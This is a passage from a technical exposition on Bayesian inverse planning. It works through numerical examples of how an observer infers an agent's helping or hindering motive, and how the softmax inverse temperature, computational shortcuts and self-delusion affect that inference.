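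This formula also shows why a costly action tells the observer more than a free one, though the reason is less direct than it seems. The actor pays the same for clearing whatever its goal, so the cost cancels out of Q₁ − Q₂. It still counts in the softmax sums, because it affects how attractive clearing is compared with staying. In the next table, clearing and blocking both have the cost in the first column, and everything else is as before:

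| Cost | P(clear), helping | P(clear), indifferent | Log-odds of helping against indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.91 |

When clearing has no cost, an indifferent actor has no reason to avoid it and does it a third of the time. As the cost rises, both actors clear less often, but the indifferent one stops sooner because it gets nothing in return. However high the cost, the log-odds here can't exceed 2, which is β times ρ times the recipient's gain from clearing compared with staying. At a very high cost, clearing is so unlikely under every hypothesis that under softmax it counts largely as a mistake, and the observer can only compare how likely each actor was to make it.

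Cost also doesn't help the observer tell helping from hindering here. The log-odds between the two after one "clear" are 4 at every cost in the table, because effort deters a helper and a hinderer equally. The observer tells them apart by the action's effect on the recipient, and needs the cost mainly to rule out indifference.

### What the calculation costs

Every hypothesis has its own planning problem. The observer solves two problems for the cheese and up to 30 for the robot. Each problem covers every arrangement of the maze. On an open grid of seven by seven squares, two agents and a boulder can stand in 49 × 48 × 47 = 110,544 arrangements, and value iteration goes through all of them on every pass. A third agent would multiply that number by 46.

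In small worlds the observer can enumerate every possibility. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that watches a person in a grid of locked doors, listens to their instructions and infers which of four gems they want. Since there were only four gems and four sets of action costs to consider, the researchers enumerated the combinations, which gives an exact answer without the random error of sampling.

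They saved effort on the planning instead. Their assistant searches outwards from the states next to the current one, rather than working out values for the whole grid in advance, and reuses the results on later turns. It therefore never plans for parts of the world that don't come up.

When there are too many hypotheses to enumerate, the observer can sample them. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend for larger problems, keeps a limited set of weighted guesses about the goal and the plan. After each new action, the program updates the weights, drops guesses with very little weight, and devotes its computation to the rest. Netanyahu and colleagues also used a sampler, SIMPLE, for the PHASE scenes.

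Poorly designed sampling can be slower than enumeration. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies an observer who sees a single snapshot of an agent and has to guess where it came from and where it is going. An earlier method simulated complete journeys, discarded those that missed the observed position, and needed more than 300,000 of them per goal on a seven-by-seven grid. The new method traces the journey forwards and backwards from the observed position, so it wastes no samples, and it reached comparable quality with ten. It borrows its techniques from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera instead of following every ray from every lamp. The experiments involved agents with object goals, and the method's fast planner requires a single goal state, which a hinderer lacks if it has to keep the recipient away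 from the flower for as long as possible.

Equilibrium models need shortcuts even more. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that finding equilibria for a kitchen with 3,420 states took too much computation. Their alternative first estimates each agent's behaviour from the data, then scores a candidate set of rewards and social weights by how far that behaviour departs from a softmax response to the other agents. In random games with three players and 512 states, its error in recovering the social weights was 0.024, compared with 0.040 for the equilibrium method, on a scale where guessing scores 1. It did better even though the data came from agents in equilibrium. But both methods had 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. An observer who sees a stranger push one boulder has much less data and must rely far more on the model of planning.

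Chen and colleagues reduce the number of actions instead. Nobody could list all the options in everyday stories, such as two people deciding how to share food, so the researchers have a language model propose a few plausible alternatives to what the people did and rate each one for effort, among other things. The inverse planning model then compares only these options. They argue that this also makes inverse planning more believable as an account of human thought, since people can't consider every possible action either. However, the proposals may leave out an option that matters. In the worked example, an observer who forgot that the actor could stay would put the probability of helping after one "clear" at 0.65 instead of 0.76, because the observer would then expect half of all indifferent actors to clear the path.

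### When the observer is part of the scene

Everything so far assumes an observer who watches from outside. A robot that wants to help someone is watching them and acting at the same time, and its own actions are part of the record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the observer must then leave its own actions out of the likelihood:

Outside observer: P(G | actions) ∝ P(G) × product over turns of P(A_self | S, G) × P(A_other | S, G)

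Observer in the scene: P(G | actions) ∝ P(G) × product over turns of P(A_other | S, G)

Here "self" is the agent that the observer controls, which for an outside observer is just another agent in the maze.

Suppose a helpful robot doesn't know whether the recipient wants the flower or the tree, and on a hunch it pushes the boulder to open the way to the flower. According to the table of action probabilities, a helper makes this push 72 per cent of the time if the recipient wants the flower and 1.3 per cent of the time if it wants the tree. If the robot applies Bayes' rule to its own push, it becomes 98 per cent sure that the recipient wants the flower, even though the recipient hasn't moved.

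The percentages describe a helper that knows the recipient's goal, and whose push is therefore evidence of that goal. The robot didn't know what the goal was when it pushed, so its push carries no information about the goal.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe the general form of this error, which they call self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A program learns to predict an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the program sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But when the program has to choose a box itself, it can only pick at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it did with the expert's, it becomes certain that it will win, although its true chance is one half.

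Their remedy is to treat the program's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which cuts the link from the action back to its usual causes:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

θ is the location of the prize, or in the maze the recipient's goal. The program can still learn from what happens after it acts. If the robot opens the way to the flower and the recipient walks straight past, that is good evidence that it wants something else.

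Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which the observer is an assistant that hasn't acted yet. It treats its own inaction as part of the person's plan and concludes that the person must want something they don't need help with. This mistake is especially bad for an assistant, because the conclusion gives it a reason to keep doing nothing.

The error can arise only if the model's predictions of the observer's own actions depend on what the observer is trying to infer. The 2009 model avoids it when the observer is the recipient and wants to know whether the actor is friendly. In that model, the recipient expects the actor to move randomly, so the recipient's own actions are equally likely whether the actor is helping or hindering, and they cancel out of Bayes' rule. A recipient that anticipates help can make the error. If its model predicts that recipients wait at the boulder when help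 is coming, it may take its own waiting there as a sign that the actor is friendly.

Wang and colleagues deliberately used the outside observer's formula for agents inside the scene. Each cook infers who is doing which task from everyone's actions, including its own, without using its private knowledge of what it intended. The cooks still worked well together. Teams of two took 35 steps on average to finish a dish, against 38 for cooks that never updated their beliefs, and teams of three took 35 against 41. Counting its own actions may help a cook stick to a task it has started, and the other cooks can see what it is doing and adapt. A helper that has misread the recipient's goal would also stick to its mistake, and the recipient may be unable to adapt.

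The argument for the correction is sound, but neither experiment measures how much difference it makes. Wang and colleagues didn't test cooks that left out their own actions, and none of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' baselines used the uncorrected formula.

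## How does the inverse temperature change the inference?

The worked example used β = 2, as Ullman and colleagues did in their maze. An observer can see neither β nor the actor's goal, and a different β would have changed the answers. Sometimes only the observer's confidence would change, and sometimes it would infer a different goal.

### From no evidence to near-certainty

The effect of β is easiest to follow in terms of regret, which is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the actor took. Each candidate goal assigns its own values, so one action can have a different regret under each goal. In the worked example, clearing the path is a helper's best action and has no regret under helping. An indifferent actor pays 0.5 for it and gets nothing back, so under indifference its regret is 0.5. The full table is:

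| Actor's goal | Clear | Stay | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hinder | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between values, so regrets can replace action values in the rule:

P(A | S, G) = exp(−β × regret of A) ÷ (sum of exp(−β × regret of A′) over all available actions A′)

When β = 0, every exponential in the softmax equals 1, so each of the n actions has probability 1/n under every goal. The likelihoods then cancel in Bayes' rule, and the posterior equals the prior no matter how many actions the observer sees.

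*The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) covers a more general case, in which an agent starts from a reference distribution over its options and a higher β moves it further towards the best one. At β = 0 the agent follows the reference distribution, which might represent habit. The observer then still learns nothing if the agent would have the same habits under every goal.

When β is small but above zero, the logarithm of the softmax rule is approximately:

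log P(A | S, G) ≈ −log n + β × (value of A − average value of all n actions)

A goal therefore gains support when the actor does better by that goal than a random choice would.

At the other extreme, the sum in the softmax rule approaches the number of actions that tie for best, which is usually one. Only the regrets in the numerator then matter, and with equal priors the log-odds approach:

log-odds of G₁ against G₂ ≈ β × (total regret under G₂ − total regret under G₁)

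The inference now favors the goal under which the actor falls least short of the best it could have done. Because β multiplies the difference in total regret between two goals, a large β turns a small difference into near-certainty. If two goals differ by 0.5 in total regret, the odds in favor of the one with less regret are 1.6 to 1 when β is 1 and 148 to 1 when β is 10.

As β increases, a single mistake by the agent distorts the inference more. Suppose a helper blocks the path by accident, and this action has a regret of 2 under helping and 0 under hindering. The odds then favour hindering by 7 to 1 at β = 1, 55 to 1 at β = 2, and 485 million to 1 at β = 10, which nearly rules out the true goal.

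Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a choice becomes a hard constraint if β is infinite. The observer keeps only the goals under which the chosen option was at least as good as every alternative. In the worked example, only helping remains after one "clear". If the actor then blocks the path, no goal remains, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. A large but finite β avoids this by favouring the goal with the least total regret.

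### When the answer itself changes

Suppose the same situation comes up three times, and the actor clears the path twice and then blocks it. The next table compares the posteriors after the first "clear" with those after all three actions, for four values of β:

| β | Help, after "clear" | Indifferent, after "clear" | Hinder, after "clear" | Help, after all three | Indifferent, after all three | Hinder, after all three |
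|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | under 0.01 |

After a single "clear", raising β only makes the observer more confident in the same answer. After all three actions, an observer who assumes β = 1 thinks the actor is probably helping, while one who assumes β = 2 thinks it is probably indifferent. The two explanations are equally probable at β = 1.47.

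When β is large, the most probable hypothesis is the one under which the actions have the least total regret. Here that is indifference, with a total of 1.5, because each of the three actions has a regret of 0.5. The total is 2 under helping, all of it from the block, and 4 under hindering.

At low β, the comparison with a random choice matters more. For a helper, clearing is 0.83 better than the average of the three actions and blocking is 1.17 worse, so two clears and a block total 0.5 above average. For an indifferent actor, clearing and blocking are each 0.17 worse than average, so the same sequence totals 0.5 below, and helping is favored. An observer who expects frequent errors can attribute the block to error, but the two clears still need explaining.

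β also affects how many clears it takes to make up for the block. At β = 1, two clears are enough to put helping back ahead of indifference. At β = 2, it takes three. At β = 10, three clears leave the two goals almost exactly level, because each clear gains 0.5 in regret, which together offsets the 1.5 lost to the block.

Which answer is correct depends on how reliable the actor really is, but the 0.99 at β = 10 is suspect. An indifferent actor with that β would produce this sequence about three times in ten million, over 100,000 times less often than an actor choosing at random. The posterior compares the candidate goals only with one another, so a goal can have a posterior probability near 1 even if it explains the actions very badly. An observer who also looks at the likelihoods would notice that something in the model is wrong, and β is an obvious candidate.

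### Reliability and the size of the stakes

A value of β means nothing without the scale of the rewards. Suppose every reward and cost in the maze is multiplied by a positive number k. Planning only adds rewards together and picks the largest total, so every action value is multiplied by k as well. If β is divided by k at the same time, the softmax rule gives exactly the same probabilities:

(β ÷ k) × (k × Q) = β × Q

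The same holds for the actor's predictions about the recipient, provided the β in those predictions is also divided by k. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this a duality between β and the reward scale, and concludes that we can infer only their product from choices. If the step cost in the maze of Ullman and colleagues were ten times higher and β were still 2, an actor with nothing to gain by moving would almost never move, rather than moving on about 40 per cent of its turns.

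Pitis also analyses a version of planning in which β changes the action values themselves. In the 2009 model, an actor may slip now but values the future as if it would choose perfectly from then on. In the alternative, known as the soft Bellman equation, having several good options is worth something in its own right:

V(S) = (1 ÷ β) × log(sum of exp(β Q(S, A)) over all available actions A)

With five equally good actions and β = 2, this adds 0.8 to the value of a state, nearly as much as one step subtracts. An actor that plans this way has some reason to move from a corner into an open room, regardless of its attitude toward the recipient. An observer who ignores this could mistake the move for an attempt to help or hinder.

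The scaling result has an awkward consequence for the social weight ρ. In the actor's softmax rule, β multiplies both parts of its reward, so its choices depend on β × ρ and on β × cost. If actions are free, only β × ρ remains. A reliable actor that cares a little then behaves exactly like an erratic actor that cares a lot. The table compares two such actors in the worked example:

| Helper | Cost of clearing or blocking | Clear | Stay | Block |
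|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but reliable (ρ = 1, β = 2) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Strong but erratic (ρ = 4, β = 0.5) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Weak but reliable (ρ = 1, β = 2) | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Strong but erratic (ρ = 4, β = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A known cost separates them because effort puts off the weak helper more. With a cost of 0.5, the log-odds between neighbouring actions are:

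log [P(clear) ÷ P(stay)] = β × (ρ − 0.5)

log [P(stay) ÷ P(block)] = β × (ρ + 0.5)

Subtracting the first log-odds from the second gives β, and ρ follows. For the weak helper, the two log-odds are 1 and 3, so β = 2. For the strong helper, they are 1.75 and 2.25, so β = 0.5. The calculation depends on how often each helper blocks the path. Each does so less than twice in a hundred turns, so in practice the observer would have to watch for a very long time to estimate that frequency.

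If the cost is also unknown, the ambiguity returns. Halving ρ and the cost while doubling β leaves every prediction unchanged, so the observer can learn only how much the actor cares relative to the cost.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss and each player makes softmax choices in response to the other's. A rational player in a low-stakes game looks just like an erratic player in a high-stakes one. They remove this ambiguity by assuming that the overall size of the reward parameters is known. They prove that both the rewards and the temperature can then be recovered, as long as play isn't completely random and the players' choices carry enough information about every parameter. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor,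 but the estimated relative importance of the different rewards is unaffected.

The players share a single temperature, which is a convenient assumption for two evenly matched opponents but a poor one for an adult helping a toddler.

### Two inverse temperatures

Ullman and colleagues also use a single β for every agent, although their model uses it for two separate predictions. The observer uses it to predict how reliably the actor will pursue its goal, and the actor uses it to predict how reliably the recipient will pursue its own. We can call the first β_actor and the second β_recipient.

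Changing β_actor leaves the actor's action values the same but changes how strictly the observer expects the actor to choose high-valued actions. Changing β_recipient alters the values themselves, because a helpful actor cares about the reward it expects the recipient to get. It can therefore change which action helps the recipient most.

Suppose the actor can open a path to the flower at a cost of 0.5, push the recipient all the way onto the flower at a cost of 1, or stay where it is for nothing. Reaching the flower is worth 2 to the recipient. A push gets it there for certain. An open path helps only if the recipient takes it, and the actor's estimate of that chance is:

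P(takes the path) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 × β_recipient))

With β_recipient = 2, the recipient has a 98 per cent chance of going through the open path. Opening the path is therefore worth 1.96 to the recipient, and a helper with ρ = 1 prefers it to pushing, which takes more effort. With β_recipient = 0, the recipient is as likely to wander off as to go through, so opening the path is worth only 1 and pushing is the better way to help. The helper's preference switches from pushing to opening the path when β_recipient rises above about 0.55.

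Now let the observer compare helping with indifference, giving them equal priors and assuming β_actor = 2 throughout:

| β_recipient | P(open), helping | P(push), helping | P(help) after "open" | P(help) after "push" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the first row, opening the path is no evidence of helping. A helper that expected the recipient to wander at random would open the path 24 per cent of the time, exactly as often as an indifferent actor would by mistake. In the second row, the same action raises the probability of helping to 0.74. The two observers assume the actor is equally reliable and differ only in what they think the actor believes about the recipient. Similarly, when someone gives a lost stranger directions instead of walking with them, whether that seems helpful depends partly on whether the speaker thought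 the stranger could follow the directions.

Hindering changes in a similar way. Closing an open path takes an expected 1.96 from a reliable recipient but only 1 from one that wanders. A hostile actor that expects the recipient to wander has less reason to spend effort on a barrier, so its failure to build one is weaker evidence that it isn't hostile.

The observer also needs a value of β to interpret the recipient's movements. In the earlier example with the flower and the tree, the observer saw the recipient's step and the actor's push and inferred a 0.67 probability that the actor was helping. If the observer had assumed β = 0.5 for the recipient's step and left the actor's values and β_actor unchanged, that probability would have been 0.48. It falls because the observer is less sure of the recipient's goal, and therefore less sure whether the actor meant to help.

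This third use of β concerns how reliable the recipient actually is, while β_recipient concerns how reliable the actor believes it to be. The model of Ullman and colleagues sets the two equal, so its actor always judges the recipient's competence correctly, but real helpers sometimes misjudge it. An actor may open a path because it expects the recipient to use it, and the recipient may then walk past. An observer who knew that the recipient was erratic, and assumed that the actor knew this too, would see little evidence that the actor meant to help.

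None of these values accounts for the recipient's failed moves, which belong to the transition function T. If a recipient repeatedly tries to go the right way and fails, an observer who sees only its positions and mistakes the failures for poor choices would set its β too low.

### What happens if the assumed value is wrong?

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) study a robot that learns what a person wants from choices such as demonstrations, comparisons or pressing a stop button. They prove two results about setting β too high.

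First, the robot grows overconfident. Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by entropy, which is highest when every candidate reward is equally probable. With β = 0 and equal priors, entropy is at its maximum. As β grows without limit, the probability of any reward under which the person's choice wasn't the best one approaches zero. Each remaining reward ends up with a probability proportional to its prior divided by the number of options that tie for best under it. Their proof covers these two extremes, but between them the probability of the leading goal can fall as β increases. After clear, clear, block, it falls from 0.52 at β = 1 to 0.49 at the changeover, then climbs again. Entropy still falls over this range because hindering becomes less probable.

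Ties also limit how strongly an action can favor one motive over another at high β. In the earlier contested-tile example, sitting on the tile is a selfish actor's only best action, but for a purely hostile actor it ties with penning the recipient in. With equal priors, the odds of selfishness against hostility therefore approach 2 to 1 as β grows.

The second result concerns mistakes. If the person makes a choice that isn't the best one under the true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most:

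exp(−β × regret of the choice)

For a helper that blocks the path, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1, 0.02 at β = 2, and two in a billion at β = 10. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as an exponential decrease, which is right for large β but too simple for small β. A helper's probability of staying put, for example, rises from 33 per cent at β = 0 to 36 per cent at β = 0.5, because staying is better for it than the average action. A low likelihood counts against the true goal only if another goal has a higher likelihood. After the actions clear, clear, block, the likelihood of every goal falls sharply as β grows, but it falls most slowly for indifference, so indifference becomes the most probable goal.

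A third proposition in the paper is meant to show that a low β does no harm when the person is perfectly rational. It states that the true reward will be among those with the highest likelihood, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof compares only the numerators of the softmax rule and omits the sums in the denominators, which differ between rewards. In the worked example, an actor with ρ = 1 that never errs will always clear the path. At β = 2, the model gives that action a probability of 0.72 if ρ = 1 and 0.99 if ρ = 3, so the observer will favor ρ = 3 over the true strength, ρ = 1.

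The simulations nevertheless support the general advice to guess a low β. Ghosal and colleagues tested a robot that chose among 1,000 candidate rewards in small grid worlds, and measured how much reward it lost by acting on what it had inferred. Overestimating β led to larger losses than underestimating it.

A later study, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion. They simulated experts with four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, and trained their program on each expert with each of the four values of β. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and compared how much probability the expert and the program gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the program did best when β understated the expert's reliability. Across the experiment, slightly underestimating reliability worked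 better than overestimating it.

Both studies judge the robot or program by its choice of actions. When an observer wants to infer an actor's motive instead, assuming too low a β can mislead it. Suppose an actor has no interest in the recipient but has a mild reason of its own to clear the path, worth 0.5 more to it than staying or blocking. The actor is very reliable, with β = 10, and clears the path ten times in a row. An observer who uses the correct β and compares this selfish goal with helping finds them almost equally probable, at 0.48 for the selfish goal and 0.52 for helping. An observer who assumes β = 1 gives helping a probability of 0.92, because at that β such a weak motive would be unlikely to produce such consistent behaviour. An observer who assumes too high a β can instead mistake the actor's errors for intentional choices.

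An observer can use a different β for different actions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes doing this when AI systems learn from people's choices between two outputs, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. The same adjustment would let an observer in the maze give less weight to a move the actor made in a hurry.

### Why unlimited data doesn't solve the problem

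*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that the softmax model is robust to any wrong positive value of β, which seems to make a wrong β much less worrying. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The inference is robust if the inferred reward ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, where a policy specifies the probability of each action in each state. By this standard, a wrong β is the only error in the model of behaviour that softmax inference tolerates. If the inferred reward only has to have the same best policies as the true one, it is enough that the actor takes its best actions most often and never rules out any action completely.

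The result follows from the scaling equivalence. After unlimited observation, the observer knows the actor's exact action probabilities. The log ratio of any two of these probabilities equals β times the difference in action value. An observer who divides this log ratio by a β that is four times too high gets value differences a quarter of their true size. Only the scale is wrong, so the observer still ranks the actions correctly.

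An observer of helping and hindering rarely has the conditions this argument requires. It may have seen only three actions, which provide very little information about the actor's exact choice probabilities. With the action sequence clear, clear, block, changing β from 1 to 2 changed which goal was most probable.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, repeat the reassuring result for β but find that the inference is not similarly robust to small errors in the observed policy, including those that come from estimating it from a sample. For example, a slightly kind actor and a slightly hostile one both behave almost at random when actions carry no penalty, so a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can make the kind one look hostile or the hostile one look kind. Small errors in the discount γ or the transition function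 T can also produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases over a very wide range of rewards, and a short list of goals may exclude them.

But a short list of goals has its own problem, which more data can't fix. The guarantee holds only if some candidate goal, combined with the assumed β, would produce the observed behaviour. When every reward function is a candidate, one of them always has the right scale to compensate for the error in β. With only three goals of fixed strength, it's possible that none of them does.

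The worked example shows what can happen. Let the actor be a genuine helper with ρ = 1, and calculate how much each turn adds, on average, to the log-odds of helping against indifference:

| True β | Assumed β | Average change in log-odds per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.64 |

In the second row, the helper is erratic but the observer thinks it is reliable. The helper blocks the path 17 per cent of the time, and the observer treats those blocks as strong evidence against helping. After 100 turns the log-odds average about −19, or more than 100 million to one against the agent being a helper, which it is. Watching for longer makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. An observer who assumes β = 2 reaches the right conclusion in the long run only if the helper's true β is above about 0.7.

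In the third row, the observer instead assumes too low a β for a reliable helper. The observer still reaches the right answer, but each turn provides less than half the evidence it would with the correct β. This fits the advice to guess low, although the list here doesn't include a selfish actor who would also clear the path.

The ranges that Ullman and colleagues allowed for ρ and the flower's value would partly correct for an error in β, because an actor with a weaker goal can behave much like a less reliable one. The correction would be incomplete because they fixed the action costs. To restore the guarantee completely, the observer would have to add copies of every goal with all rewards and costs scaled up or down together. A helper with all rewards and costs scaled to a quarter and β = 2 behaves exactly like the original helper with β = 0.5, so adding these copies amounts to inferring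 β along with the goal.

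## How should the inverse temperature be set, and when is softmax the wrong model?

The value of β can determine which goal the observer judges most likely, so the observer needs a reason for choosing a particular value. Researchers have taken β from earlier studies, fitted it to people's judgements, and measured it on tasks where they knew the actor's goal. An observer can also treat β as another unknown and infer it. All these methods assume that the actor errs in the way softmax describes, which isn't true of every actor.

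### Copying a value from earlier work

Ullman and colleagues took β = 2 from an earlier maze study by Baker's group. Other researchers have chosen quite different values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, assumed β = 10 for simulated agents in small random worlds. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, used 1 for the softmax observer that they compared with their own. The rewards differed too:

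| Study | β | Rewards and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six values from 0.25 to 4 | Cost proportional to distance moved, and no further cost at the goal |
| Ullman and colleagues | 2 | 1 for a step, 0.1 for staying, goal worth 0.5 to 2.5 a turn |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 1 | 1 for reaching the goal, discount of 0.9 |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 | Rewards of four possible sizes in three of ten states |
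| Ghosal and colleagues | 1 as the default | A reward for each of four tile colours, with squares adding up to 1 |

Copying a value of β is quick, but it ignores the reward scale. In the maze of Ullman and colleagues, if an actor heading for a flower worth 1 takes a step the wrong way, it arrives two turns late and loses about 3.8. At β = 2, the right step is therefore more than 1,000 times as probable as the wrong one. Under the 2007 rewards, which subtract 1 per step, the same mistake loses only 2. The right step is then 55 times as probable, so an actor with the same β is much more erratic.

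*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an expert's shortfall in reward grows with the square of the difference between its inverse temperature and the assumed one. A value that is nearly right therefore does little harm, but one copied from a maze with different rewards could be several times too high or too low.

### Fitting β to people's judgements

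Baker and colleagues ran each of their models at six values of β and correlated the predictions with people's ratings. This table shows the results for the model with a single fixed goal and for the model with changing goals, when the chance of a change is 0.25 per step:

| β | Experiment 1, fixed goal | Experiment 1, changing goals | Experiment 2, fixed goal | Experiment 2, changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
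| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Changing β sixteenfold moves the correlation by at most 0.08 in any column, while letting the goal change moves it by 0.10 to 0.35. The best β for the changing-goal model is 2 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, although both used the same paths. Ratings like these provide little information about β, partly because overconfidence doesn't lower a model's correlation as long as its predictions rise and fall in proportion to people's ratings.

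β also trades off against the chance of a change of goal. If an agent turns round halfway, the model can treat the turn as a slip, which requires a low β, or as a change of mind, which doesn't.

A β fitted in this way describes what observers assume about actors. In these experiments it can't describe the actor itself, because the researchers designed the paths and the "alien" had no reliability of its own to measure. This β is suitable for predicting what people will think, but not for finding out whether an actor really means to help, unless people judge the actor's reliability correctly. If adults overestimate how reliably toddlers act on their intentions, a model fitted to adults' judgements will reproduce their mistakes about what clumsy toddlers intend.

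### Measuring the actor's reliability

To measure the actor's own β, the observer needs to watch it on a task whose rewards are known. The estimate is the value that makes its choices most probable:

β̂ = the β that maximises the sum over choices of log P(choice | known reward, β)

Suppose an actor chooses 25 times between two options that differ in value by 1, and picks the better one 22 times. The estimated inverse temperature is log(22 ÷ 3), or about 2. This estimate is not very precise, since the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. If the actor had picked the better option every time, the estimate would have been infinite.

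Ghosal and colleagues tested this method with simulated people in a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. They gave each simulated person four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and fitted β. They then inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. The average error in β was 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the type of feedback. When the simulated people followed softmax and were very erratic, the fitted β led to much better inferences than a default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

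A harder test used simulated people who were systematically biased, giving too little weight to the future and too much to the most intense moment of an experience. On a scale where 0 means no loss of reward and 1 means doing no better than chance, the robot's loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the fitted β's improvement over the default is fairly clear, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 is not.

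Fitting β did not help when the simulated people were too optimistic about their chances. Their fitted β varied more from one reward to another, so a value measured on one task was a poor guide to the next. With extremely short-sighted people, β was stable and softmax reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, but it fit about equally well for every candidate reward, so the observer couldn't tell which was the true one.

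Seven people also took part in a small study. Each saw five known rewards and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. Ghosal and colleagues made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding if the player did nothing. For the comparisons, people could take as long as they liked to choose between two finished paths. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. Fitting improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The benefit was greatest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Because only seven people took part, the evidence may be weaker than these p-values suggest.

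The contrast between demonstrations and comparisons suggests that β depends on both the person and the task. An actor that walks reliably to its own flower may still be clumsy at clearing boulders for someone else. The best way to calibrate β for a helping task would be to use another helping task, in which the observer has told the actor whom to help and what that recipient wants. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't always get a person to adopt a known goal, and an observer watching strangers can't do it at all.

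### Treating β as unknown

An observer who can't measure β can put a prior on it and sum:

P(G | actions) ∝ P(G) × (sum over β of P(β) × P(actions | G, β))

If β is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 with equal prior probability, the earlier sequence, in which the actor clears the path twice and then blocks it, gives posteriors of 0.48 for helping, 0.41 for indifference and 0.12 for hindering. With β fixed at 2, indifference was the most probable goal. Helping is now the most probable because the sequence is also evidence about β. Such inconsistent behaviour is improbable for a reliable actor with any of the three goals, so the posterior for β = 0.5 rises to 0.54 and the posterior for β = 4 drops to 0.01.

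Summing over the actor's β takes almost no extra computation, because the observer uses β only after computing the action values. Summing over β_recipient, the reliability that the actor attributes to the recipient, takes much more, because each value requires a new round of planning.

The drawback is that a low β can explain any behaviour to some degree, so the observer may mistake an actor whose goal isn't on its list for a very erratic helper. The prior on β also affects the answer, and a few actions can't correct a bad prior. Ullman and colleagues kept β fixed, and in 2026 Bajgar and colleagues still left the joint inference of β and the action values to future work.

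β can also differ between agents or change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models an agent that is still discovering what it likes:

P(A at time t) ∝ exp(β × R̂(A) at time t)

R̂ is the agent's current estimate of the reward. The total error in R̂ may keep growing, but more slowly than time does, so the average error approaches zero. Softmax alone doesn't describe learning, and an agent with a constant β keeps making mistakes at the same rate. The same work notes that softmax could describe exploration if β rose without limit. When a new helper doesn't yet know the recipient's tastes, early mistakes should be weaker evidence of intent than later ones.

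This freedom should be limited, because if every action can have its own β, the observer can discount any action that doesn't fit by setting its β to zero. An adjustment such as a lower β for hurried moves is safer if the observer decides on it before seeing the actor's moves.

### What softmax assumes about mistakes

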